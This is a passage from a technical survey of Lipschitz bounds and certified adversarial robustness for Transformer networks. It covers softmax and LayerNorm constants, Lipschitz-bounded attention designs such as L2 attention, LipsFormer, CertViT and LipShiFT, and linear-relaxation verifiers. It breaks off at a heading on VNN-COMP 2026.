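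- Between the attention layers there are feed-forward layers, which usually contain two matrices and an activation function such as GELU. Luo and colleagues put GELU's constant at about 1.13. If both matrices have norm 1, each residual feed-forward layer contributes a factor of up to 2.13, or about 9,000 over twelve layers.
- A real layer has several heads. The standard bound adds up the constants of the heads, each multiplied by the norm of its output matrix.
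- The calculation assumes that ‖A‖R² is 1, but in trained BERT and GPT-2 it is at least about 100. At 100, the bound for one layer with 197 tokens is about 4,900 instead of 54, and twelve layers multiply to about 10⁴⁴.
- It leaves out the normalisation layers, the step that turns patches into tokens, and the final classifier.

As with ordinary networks, multiplying the layers' constants also tends to overestimate the constant of the whole.

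### LayerNorm and tokens with little spread

LayerNorm, the most common normalisation layer, subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Its output tokens therefore have limited length, which is why attention has a bound inside a Transformer. But dividing by a very small σ magnifies small differences, and *LipsFormer* (2023) points out that LayerNorm's derivative grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

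A large token can cause this as easily as a small one. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a token whose entries are all 100, which has a large norm but no spread. With three such entries, raising the first by any amount, however small, makes plain LayerNorm return about (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), and lowering it instead reverses all three signs.

In practice, programmers add a small constant ε under the square root and divide by

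$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon} .$$

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this gives LayerNorm a global Lipschitz constant. The constant can still be large. If ε is 10⁻⁵ and the learned scales are 1, raising the first entry of the example token by 0.01 moves the output by 1.44, or 144 times as far. For smaller changes, the factor gets closer to its maximum of 1/√ε, or about 316.

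Published bounds are looser than that. Both *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) and *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) multiply 1/√ε by roughly the number of entries in a token, often several hundred. This factor is unnecessary in the l2 norm, because subtracting the mean never makes a vector longer.

With learned scales of 1, LayerNorm gives a token of 768 entries a length of about √768, or 27.7, the typical length in the untrained GPT-2. Producing tokens of length 1 instead requires scales of 1/27.7, which reduce LayerNorm's largest factor from 316 to 11.4. Even with this smaller factor, adding LayerNorm to the twelve-layer example raises the product for the twelve attention layers from about 10²¹ to 3 × 10³³.

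This worst case occurs only for tokens with almost no spread. LayerNorm doesn't magnify differences this much in tokens with moderate spread, and it shrinks them in tokens with very large spread. A global bound can't be lowered to reflect this, because it must also cover tokens with almost no spread.

### The constant of softmax

Many researchers assumed that the softmax function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that it is 1/2 in every lₚ norm. The proof begins with the table of slopes. If the weights are p₁ to pₙ, the slope of weight i with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and with respect to score j it is −pᵢpⱼ. Ignoring the signs, the slopes in row i add up to

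$$p_i(1-p_i) + p_i\sum_{j \ne i} p_j = 2p_i(1-p_i) \le \frac12 .$$

The largest row sum is the Lipschitz constant in the l-infinity norm, and the largest column sum is the constant in the l1 norm. The table is symmetric, so both have the same limit of 1/2. A standard inequality extends this limit to every norm in between, including l2.

No smaller constant is possible. If two scores are 0 and eight are −20, two of the weights are almost exactly 1/2. Nair found a small change in these scores that moves the weights by 0.49999995 times the size of the change. This rules out the constant of 1/4 that an earlier paper reported.

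Softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 doesn't give attention a global bound, because it only limits how far the weights move when the scores move, and the scores are products of tokens. In the example with 0, s and −s, moving the zero token by t changes its scores with the other two tokens by ts and −ts. The weights change in proportion to ts, and attention then multiplies them by values of size s. The factor s² comes from these two multiplications by s, which the softmax constant doesn't cover.

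### A bound that uses the attention weights

The square-root bound depends only on the size of the tokens and the matrices. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that also uses the attention weights at the input in question. If X is the matrix of all tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights, and Jᵢ is the softmax's table of slopes for token i, the slope of one head at X is at most

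$$\|W_V\|\,\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|J_i\|\Big).$$

The first term covers the change in the values while the weights stay fixed, and the second covers the change in the weights. Yudin and colleagues also found a close upper limit for ‖Jᵢ‖. If a is the largest weight for token i and b is the second largest, then

$$\|J_i\| \le a\,(1 - a + b) .$$

This limit is 0.5 when two tokens share all the weight equally. It falls to 0.03 when one token has 98% of the weight and two others have 1% each, and to 0.005 when 197 tokens have equal weights. Attention is therefore most sensitive when the weight is split evenly between two tokens, and least sensitive when it is concentrated on one token or spread almost evenly across many. Averaged over the heads and layers of a vision Transformer, the limit was 3.5% above the exact value, while an earlier limit that used only the largest weight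 was 85% above it.

Yudin and colleagues compared their bound with earlier ones on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using ViT-L, a large vision Transformer with 196 patches per image. Their bound was considerably tighter. It isn't tighter for every input, though, because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n when the tokens point in similar directions, so they also improved the constant in the square-root bound.

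These improvements tighten the bound in the twelve-layer example. If token vectors have norm at most 1 and ‖A‖ = 1, all scores lie between −1 and 1, so no attention weight among 197 tokens can exceed e²/(e² + 196), or about 0.036. The formula based on attention weights then gives at most 17 for every permitted sequence.

| Bound for 197 tokens, with all norms at most 1 | One attention layer | Twelve residual layers |
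|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound | 54 | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Square-root bound with the improved constant | 42 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Bound that doesn't depend on length | 30 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Bound from the largest possible attention weights | 17 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |

For a single layer, the best bound is about a third of the first, and it lowers the product by a factor of nearly a million. The product is still 10¹⁵, which is far too large for a certificate of any practical size.

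### One point and a whole ball

A certificate has to cover every input within the radius, so it needs the steepest slope anywhere in that ball, not just the slope at the input. Suppose an attacker can change the first of the tokens 0.5, 10 and −10, and the sign of that token's output decides the class. The output is 9.9 and the slope is 0.75. Dividing the output by the slope suggests a radius of 13, but the output reaches zero when the first token does, at a distance of only 0.5. Over that distance, the slope rises from 0.75 to 67.

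Yudin and colleagues correctly define the local Lipschitz constant as the largest slope within a ball, but they state their formula for a single point and leave the maximum over the ball implicit. They say the bound extends to a neighbourhood because softmax is continuous, but not how large the neighbourhood is or how much the bound increases across it. The slopes that Castin and colleagues measured on text also apply only at the points where they measured them.

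Luo and colleagues reproduce an earlier bound that does cover a ball of radius r around an input x:

$$n(n+1)\,\big(\|x\| + r\big)^2\,\Big(\|W_V\|\,\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\| + \|W_V\|\Big).$$

This bound grows much faster with sequence length. If ‖x‖ is the combined length of all the tokens, the bound exceeds 15 million for 197 tokens of length 1 and matrices of norm 1, even when r is zero.

In a deep network, the ball also grows with each layer. Suppose an attacker can move the tokens by a total distance of 0.01, and each residual layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 18, which is 1 plus the 17 from the table. After two layers, the ball guaranteed to contain the perturbed sequence has a radius of 0.01 × 18², or about 3.2. Two tokens of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the ball now includes sequences in which a completely different token has replaced the original. A local bound for the third layer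 must therefore allow for attention weights very different from those at the original input, and it loses most of its advantage over a global bound. Verifiers for trained Transformers keep more information about the possible sequences by using linear relaxations of the attention scores and weights.

### Loose bounds and fragile networks

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers can give a bound far larger than the network's behaviour suggests. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer of 145 million parameters with modified attention, no LayerNorm and a cap on the norm of every weight matrix. The version that matched an ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴ for the whole network. Yet its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. They conclude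 that the network operates far from the worst case. The evidence is indirect, because small outputs can still have steep slopes, as in the example with three tokens. But activations this small would be hard to reconcile with a network that came anywhere near a constant of 10²⁶⁴.

The measurements on text also suggest that the bounds are loose for ordinary inputs. At 100 tokens, the square-root rate gives a factor of 10 and the fourth-root rate a factor of 3.2. If both rates have the same constant, this difference compounds to a factor of a million over twelve layers.

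But ordinary Transformers are fragile. Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B, a smaller vision Transformer, on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. It classified 91.05% of the unmodified test images correctly but only 2.10% under AutoAttack at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. Its certified accuracy at that radius therefore can't exceed 2.10%, however tight the proof.

They also trained a version with a penalty that pushes attention weights towards the insensitive patterns, nearly uniform or concentrated on one token. Such penalties lowered the measured slopes of the whole network at the test images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 3.62%, and clean accuracy fell to 88.83%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the most effective setting raised accuracy under attack from 6.86% to 11.95% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.00% to 96.37%. Less sensitive attention at the test images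 helped a little, but almost all the images in both datasets that the networks classified correctly still had adversarial examples within 2/255. Certifying those images at this radius would require a more robust network as well as a tighter bound.

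## Transformers rebuilt to have a Lipschitz bound

Because standard attention has no useful Lipschitz bound, several groups have redesigned the Transformer to have one. A small, known Lipschitz constant would make it possible to certify a Transformer's predictions from the margin of a single forward pass, as LipNeXt does. Some redesigns compute the attention scores differently, some cap the weights, and some remove attention.

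### Scores from distances

The first redesign came from Kim and colleagues, in the same paper that proved ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant. Their L2 attention scores two tokens by the distance between query and key instead of by their product:

$$P_{ij} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_Q x_i - W_K x_j\|_2^2}{\sqrt{m}}\right),$$

where m is again the number of entries in a query, and the weights for each token still add up to 1.

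The earlier example with the tokens 0, s and −s shows why this helps. If all the learned weights are 1, the zero token gives itself a score of 0 and each of the others a score of −s². When s is 10, the two distant tokens get practically no weight, and the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is 1, compared with 67 for ordinary attention. For general s, the slope is

$$\frac{1+4s^2e^{-s^2}}{1+2e^{-s^2}},$$

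which never exceeds 1.65.

The argument requires the query and key matrices to be the same. Each token's query then equals its key, so its score with itself is always the highest possible. With different matrices, a query can lie far from its own key and halfway between the keys of two distant tokens. The weight then splits between those two tokens, and a tiny movement shifts it from one to the other. Kim and colleagues prove that, without this tying, L2 attention has no Lipschitz constant in general. Their proof of the bound also needs an extra linear map at the end of each head, which they consider harmless in practice.

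With both changes, the l2 bound is a product of factors for the weight matrices and

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(4\,\phi^{-1}(n-1)+1\big), \qquad \phi(x)=x\,e^{x+1},$$

where n is the number of tokens. The inverse function φ⁻¹ grows slightly more slowly than log n, so the bound grows roughly as √n log n. It is about 190 for 197 tokens and 590 for 1,000 tokens if the other factors are 1. The square-root bound for ordinary attention is lower, at 54, when no token is longer than 1, but it rises to about 4,900 at the token sizes found in BERT and GPT-2. L2 attention keeps its bound of 190 for tokens of any size. Twelve residual layers with this bound still multiply to about 2 × 10²⁷.

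At least some of the bound's growth with sequence length reflects growth in the layer's true Lipschitz constant. In the l-infinity norm, the bound grows only as log n, where n is the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues searched for the inputs at which a small layer's output changes fastest, using 100 to 1,000 tokens, and the slopes they found increased at about the same rate as the bound.

### The cost in language modelling

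Kim and colleagues trained Transformers to predict the next character of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table gives the test loss, where lower is better, for models trained with a fixed learning rate. For the models in the last column, they divided each attention layer by its l-infinity bound, so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

| Layers | Ordinary attention | L2 attention, tied matrices | L2 attention divided by its bound |
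|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | – | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | – | 1.027 | 1.029 |

Changing the score formula barely affected performance, and tying the matrices had a small effect. Dividing by the bound noticeably raised the loss at the same depth, but adding layers removed most of that increase. The lowest losses were 1.017 for ordinary attention, 1.008 for L2 attention and 1.029 for the divided version. At a fixed learning rate, ordinary attention failed to train with more than 10 layers.

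Kim and colleagues divided attention by its Lipschitz bound to make the layers invertible, not to certify robustness. Their method requires each attention layer to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, but with the residual connection, each layer can still nearly double a change in its input. Over sixteen layers, the bound allows attention alone to amplify a change by a factor of almost 65,536.

### LipsFormer and stable training

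*LipsFormer* replaced more of the architecture. Its scaled cosine attention shrinks every query, key and value to a length of at most 1 before using it. A query q becomes

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{\|q\|^2+\varepsilon}},$$

so no score can be large, however long the original tokens are. The published bound grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 197 tokens it is about 78,000, even if ε and all other factors are 1.

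Most of the 78,000 comes from looseness in the proof. The total change in one token's attention weights is at most the largest change in any of its scores. Since every value vector has length at most 1, this is enough to replace n² with √n and reduce 78,000 to about 29. The remaining problem is a factor of 1/√ε, which comes from queries, keys and values close to zero and equals 1,000 if ε is one millionth.

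CenterNorm takes the place of LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries but doesn't divide by their standard deviation, so it cannot magnify small differences. Its constant for a token of D entries is D/(D − 1), or 1.0013 for 768 entries. The third replacement is a weighted residual connection, x + αf(x), with a small learned α for each channel. If there are M residual blocks, α is 1/M and no block has a constant above κ, then the constant of the whole stack is at most

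$$\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{M}\right)^{M} \le e^{\kappa}.$$

For κ = 1 this is 2.7 at any depth, whereas ordinary residual connections would allow 2ᴹ.

*LipsFormer* used these bounds to make training stable. Its smallest model of one type reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for the Transformer it was based on. It trained without warmup, the usual practice of starting with a very low learning rate. Putting ordinary attention or LayerNorm back into the model made training fail. The paper reports no certified accuracy. The matrices have a spectral norm of 1 at the start of training, but their norms can grow afterwards. Newhouse and colleagues later trained a language model of this design and computed a Lipschitz bound of 10¹³⁰. They also note that the official code may set ε to zero, in which case no bound exists.

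### Certified vision models with L2 attention

Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*, computed certificates. They start from a trained vision Transformer, replace its attention with L2 attention, and retrain only the new layers. They then alternate two steps on each layer. The first moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, which lowers the layer's norm. The second moves the weights back until the layer roughly reproduces its original outputs on the training data. A final round of training recovers some of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took about as much computation as training the original network.

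*LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) presents a later design, LipShiFT, which has no attention. The table compares both designs with convolutional networks at an l2 radius of 36/255. CHORD LiResNet is an improved version of LiResNet that trains on generated images. The attacked accuracies in the CertViT rows were measured with PGD, and the others with the stronger AutoAttack.

| Model | CIFAR-10: clean / attacked / certified | Tiny ImageNet: clean / attacked / certified |
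|---|---|---|
| CertViT, L2 attention | 75.1% / 42.7% / 33.1% | 36.3% / 13.1% / 2.3% |
| CertViT's method on small convolutional networks | 81.2% / 69.8% / 69.1% | 38.1% / 34.9% / 26.3% |
| LipShiFT, shifts | 71.8% / 65.0% / 63.2% | 36.2% / 32.1% / 28.1% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 87.0% / 82.3% / 78.1% | 48.4% / 42.9% / 37.0% |

CertViT's low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the model's vulnerability to attack. PGD at this small radius lowers accuracy by 32 points, and a loose bound can account for at most the remaining 10. The second row is the fairest test of attention because it shows the same procedure on a smaller convolutional network (2.5 million parameters compared with 4.1 million). That network's clean accuracy is 6 points higher and its certified accuracy is 36 points higher.

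Gupta and Verma applied the method to 14 pretrained ImageNet models, and it certified images for only the two smallest kinds. One had 57.9% clean and 21.7% certified accuracy, and the other had 67.2% and 17.3%. The remaining twelve had Lipschitz bounds between 73 and 4 × 10¹⁰. Even with the lowest of these bounds, certifying an image at radius 36/255 requires a margin of 14.6.

Even the two successes are open to doubt. The better one has a reported Lipschitz bound of 10.9. If that is spread evenly over the 24 residual connections of a twelve-layer Transformer, each added branch has a constant of about 0.1. The L2 attention bound for 197 tokens already includes a factor of 190, so the weights would have to be tiny, yet the model lost less than 5 points of clean accuracy. Gupta and Verma describe how they compute the bound for linear, convolutional and attention layers, but they give no factor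 for LayerNorm. If the certified models kept the LayerNorm of the pretrained ones, their true constants could be much larger than reported.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), the paper that introduced LiResNet, also tested Transformers with every non-Lipschitz operation replaced. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, none of the variants outperformed LiResNet in the same configuration. The paper concludes that the available bounds for attention were not tight enough.

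### Replacing attention with shifts

LipShiFT shifts some of the image's channels by a fixed step, much as LipNeXt does, and uses CenterNorm, MinMax activations and the EMMA loss. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 30 points above CertViT's, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing attention, because LipShiFT also trains from scratch for large margins and has 49 million parameters, twelve times as many as CertViT's CIFAR-10 model. Menon and colleagues list CertViT's model at 41 million parameters in their comparison table, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The same error explains their statement that LipShiFT wins on Tiny ImageNet with a model half the size, as CertViT's model there has 9.1 million parameters.

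Menon and colleagues describe LipShiFT as a Transformer-based architecture, and it keeps the Transformer's alternation between mixing positions and processing each position separately. But it mixes positions with fixed shifts instead of attention, which is hard to bound because it computes its mixing weights from the input. The results therefore suggest that a certified image classifier may not need attention, but they don't show how well attention can be certified. Fixed shifts lose little in images, where the relevant neighbours are usually close by, but they cannot select the word that matters in a text, which may be anywhere in the sequence.

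Another problem with LipShiFT's certificates is that, during evaluation, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate used in training, to compensate for dropout's regularisation. This is valid for a deterministic certificate only if the network in use scales its values by the same factor.

Whether dropout lowers the Lipschitz constant at test time depends on the version. In the original version, which Kim and colleagues describe, the network multiplies its values by 1 − p at test time, a step with a Lipschitz constant of 1 − p. Current software, including the PyTorch library that LipShiFT uses, usually enlarges the surviving values during training instead and changes nothing at test time. Even the original version wouldn't justify multiplying a residual block's whole bound by 1 − p, because dropout shrinks only the added branch. If the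 branch has a constant of 0.5 and p is 0.6, the block's bound is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, while the scaled formula gives 0.4 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.6.

An unjustified factor of 1 − p makes every certified radius too large by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The error is 11% at p = 0.1, and at p = 0.6 a certificate reported for a radius of 36/255 covers only 14.4/255. Menon and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.6 and found that the highest rate gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this scaling. The reported certified accuracy of 63.2% may still be close to the truth, since accuracy under AutoAttack at the full radius is 65.0%, but without a valid Lipschitz constant it is only an estimate.

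### Capping the weights of a language model

Newhouse and colleagues kept the products of queries and keys in attention and enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They measured the size of a token's vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its length divided by the square root of its number of entries, and the size of a sequence by the largest RMS among its tokens. For weight matrices, they used the spectral norm, rescaled to match the RMS.

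After every training step, they apply a cap to each matrix. The simplest version divides the whole matrix by a constant if its norm is too high, which also shrinks directions that were already small. A gentler version, the spectral soft cap, changes each singular value σ in two steps:

$$\sigma' = \sigma - a\sigma^3, \qquad \sigma'' = \sigma' + a\sigma'^3 .$$

With a = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. The computation needs only matrix multiplications. The cap works best with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. This makes it possible to set a just large enough to cancel the growth from each step. AdamW, the more common optimizer, does not guarantee such a maximum. In 800 small Transformers trained on the works of Shakespeare, Muon reached lower losses than AdamW at lower Lipschitz bounds.

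The architecture changes too. Attention divides its scores by the number of entries in a query instead of by its square root, and there is no LayerNorm. With N layers, the residual connection becomes a weighted average,

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,f(x),$$

which has a constant of 1 if f does. Attention meets that condition in this norm, after a further division by 3, as long as no token has an RMS above 1.

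To bound the whole network, the program first computes the largest RMS that any token can have at each layer. It uses those limits to bound each attention layer, and then updates the running constant L at every residual connection to

$$L\left(\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{L_f}{N}\right),$$

where L_f is the constant of the added part. If all the norms are 1, L stays at 1 at any depth. If the cap is 16, a feed-forward layer with two matrices can have a constant of 256. In a twelve-layer network, each one then multiplies L by about 22, which gives 10¹⁶ for all twelve. Attention adds far more, because the limits on token size also multiply from layer to layer and raise the constant of every later attention layer.

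On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a published baseline with twice as many layers, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be well tuned. A model with a bound of 6.02 had a loss of 1.20. Internet text was much harder. The next table gives results for models with 145 million parameters.

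| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Cap of 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Cap of 8, soft | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer design, no cap | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Cap of 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The version that matched the ordinary model needed four times as much training text. Without any cap, the same architecture failed to train. Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they found no principled way to choose the caps and that the bound rises rapidly with depth unless all norms are held to 1.

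### What a bound on a language model could certify

A language model's output is one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the prediction is certain to stay the same while the list of scores moves by less than M/√2. If the vocabulary has V tokens, an RMS change of Lr in the scores is an l2 change of √V Lr. The prediction therefore holds while no input token's vector moves by an RMS of more than

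$$r = \frac{M}{L\sqrt{2V}} .$$

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a comfortable margin of 5 gives it a certified radius of 0.0016. The same margin gives a radius of 0.22 for the Shakespeare model, which has a bound of 2 and a vocabulary of 65 characters. With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the radius is about 10⁻²⁶⁶, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

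An attacker on a text model replaces words or characters, which changes token vectors by a large amount in these units. Two unrelated token vectors with an RMS of 1 differ by about 1.4, so neither of the small bounds covers replacing even one typical token, though both would cover slight noise added to all the vectors at once. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their Transformers. They also ran the larger models' matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, and the bound does not account for rounding.

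A guarantee for text needs a different measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) that limits how much each layer's output can change for a given number of edits to the text. One forward pass then certifies that a given number of insertions, deletions or substitutions cannot change the model's answer.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

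Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz-bounded Transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

Their judgement about radii holds for accuracy at a given radius. Read literally, it conflicts with CertViT, which reports certificates at 36/255, the standard radius for convolutional networks. CertViT's certified accuracy at that radius is 33.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 80% for the largest LipNeXt, and its ImageNet results depend on the doubtful bounds. LipShiFT comes closer but has no attention, and its radii depend on the dropout factor.

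Two other papers could challenge it. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes all the linear operations in attention orthogonal and bounds the softmax separately. It reports deterministic certificates on several language tasks that are better than those of earlier methods for Transformers. If the scores are still products of tokens, orthogonal matrices alone cannot bound the slope, because in the example with 0, s and −s every learned weight is 1 and the slope still grows with s². The design must therefore also limit the tokens or the scores. The comparisons are with other certified Transformers on text, so they don't show that attention can match convolutional networks on images.

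The second, from *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* by Havens, Araujo and colleagues, keeps ordinary attention and bounds its sensitivity only around the given input. The paper reports non-vacuous certificates for vision Transformers, meaning certified radii large enough to be of some use. This is a weaker claim than parity with convolutional networks. More recent theory, such as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), concerns which functions a Lipschitz-bounded Transformer can represent, but a network that can represent a robust classifier may still have a bound too loose to certify it.

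## Certifying a Transformer that has already been trained

Ordinary attention has no useful global Lipschitz bound, but a certificate only has to cover inputs near one particular text or image. A verifier can therefore try to bound every value the trained network could compute for those inputs, as bound propagation does for convolutional networks. For text, another method is to delete words at random many times and take a vote among the network's predictions, which requires no analysis of the network itself.

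### Linear bounds through an attention layer

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what was to their knowledge the first verification method for Transformers. It extends linear relaxation to attention, so that every number inside the network has a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input. An attention layer takes five steps:

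1. Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the tokens, so the program obtains their bounds by substitution, without new error.
2. Each score is a sum of products of a query entry and a key entry, and both factors are uncertain.
3. The exponential of a score lies above any tangent to the curve and below the straight line that joins the ends of the score's range.
4. To divide by the sum of the exponentials, the program bounds one over that sum and then multiplies.
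5. The output is a sum of products of attention weights and values, and again both factors are uncertain.

In a ReLU network, every multiplication has a fixed weight as one of its factors. Here three of the five steps multiply two uncertain numbers. If q and k lie between the limits l and u, Shi and colleagues use

$$l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k \;\le\; qk \;\le\; u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k .$$

The lower bound holds because (q − l_q)(k − l_k) can't be negative, and the upper bound holds because (q − l_q)(u_k − k) can't be negative.

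If q and k both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so an uncertainty of 10% grows to about 20%. Multiplying by a value between 0.9 and 1.1 widens the range to between 0.73 and 1.33. These ranges are exact if the three numbers vary independently, but in attention they all come from the same tokens. If, for example, k falls by as much as q rises, so that k = 2 − q, and the value equals q, then the product of all three lies between 0.89 and 1.09.

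| Quantity | True range | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query times key | 0.990 to 1.000 | 0.810 to 1.210 | 0.990 to 1.030 |
| The result times the value | 0.891 to 1.089 | 0.729 to 1.331 | 0.891 to 1.133 |

The linear bounds are much tighter because the changes in q and k largely cancel. But their upper limit is 0.03 too high after the first product and 0.044 too high after the second, and a deep network repeats these steps in every layer.

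The division in softmax causes a similar problem. If two tokens have scores between 0.81 and 1.21, their exponentials lie between 2.25 and 3.35. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives an upper bound of 0.75 on the attention weight. The weight can't exceed 0.60, because the numerator is also one of the two terms added in the denominator. Linear bounds preserve only part of this connection.

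### The first certified text classifiers

Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, four attention heads and 256 numbers per token. The largest had about 1.6 million weights, not counting the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words). They dropped the division by the standard deviation from LayerNorm, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same. They did not attempt BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly.

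The table shows how far an attacker can move the embedding of one word, in the l2 norm, without changing the predicted label. Yelp contains customer reviews, and SST contains sentences from film reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the label. All distances are averages over ten sentences of at most 32 words.

| Dataset | Layers | Clean accuracy | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
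|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 91.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| | 2 | 91.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| | 3 | 91.6% | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 83.2% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| | 2 | 83.5% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| | 3 | 83.9% | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

On Yelp, going from one layer to three shrinks the certified radius almost sevenfold, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word stays almost the same. This suggests that the smaller radius comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a point that corresponds to no word could change the label at a shorter distance. When the attacker can perturb two words in a sentence of at most 16, the average radius for three layers falls to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST.

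Working backwards through the whole network also takes a lot of time and memory. Every output of attention depends on every input position, so the number of matrices needed for a sentence of n words is proportional to n². Shi and colleagues reduce this to a multiple of n by expressing the bounds on each attention layer directly in terms of the few words that the attacker can change. On models with a quarter of the usual hidden size, this cut the computation time on a Titan X graphics processor from 140–181 seconds to about 25 seconds, with almost the same radii.

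DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues published in 2021, replaced the pairs of linear bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example, q is 1 + 0.1e and k is 1 − 0.1e, so their product is 1 − 0.01e². Replacing e² with a new unknown between 0 and 1 gives the exact range, 0.99 to 1. Bonaert and colleagues reported certified radii on average 28 times larger than those of earlier methods. They also certified long sentences against an attacker who may replace each word with any of its synonyms.

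Depth remains a problem with zonotopes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about a model's inner workings from one input to all nearby inputs. On a small synthetic Transformer with four layers, passing zonotopes from layer to layer at a radius of 0.005 certified 12.5% of the tested statements at layer 2 and none at layer 3. A single linear approximation of all the preceding layers recovered the lost certificates, but the method estimates its error from 30 sampled points. The error could be larger elsewhere, so the recovered certificates are not proofs.

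The largest safe radius can be computed exactly for very small models. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) frames the search for it as a mixed-integer optimisation problem with quadratic constraints, for Transformers that use sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. On a lane-departure warning task, these Transformers were not necessarily more robust than simple fully connected networks.

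### Exact softmax bounds and branch and bound

Recent work has tightened individual steps of the relaxation. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) starts from a range for each attention score and computes the exact minimum of the softmax-weighted average over those ranges. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's number, so the average is lowest when the tokens with low numbers have their highest possible scores and all the others have their lowest. A program can find this minimum by sorting the tokens by their numbers and trying every dividing line, which takes 198 trials for 197 tokens. In the example with two tokens, this gives the correct limit of 0.60 instead of 0.75. The result is exact only if the scores can vary independently, which isn't possible for scores computed from the same tokens.

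*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tightens the bounds on the product of queries and keys, among other steps. More than one plane can bound a product from below, and taking the higher of two such planes at each point gives a tighter bound than either alone. This maximum equals the first plane plus a ReLU of the second minus the first, so verifiers can use the good relaxations they already have for ReLUs.

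When the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound. For a product or an exponential, it splits the range of an input, because these functions don't have the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU. In the example with q and k between 0.9 and 1.1, the lower plane is at most 0.04 below the true product. Splitting the range of q at 1 halves this maximum error in both cases. The leading verification program, α,β-CROWN, does this with a method called GenBaB.

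### Vision Transformers in VNN-COMP 2026

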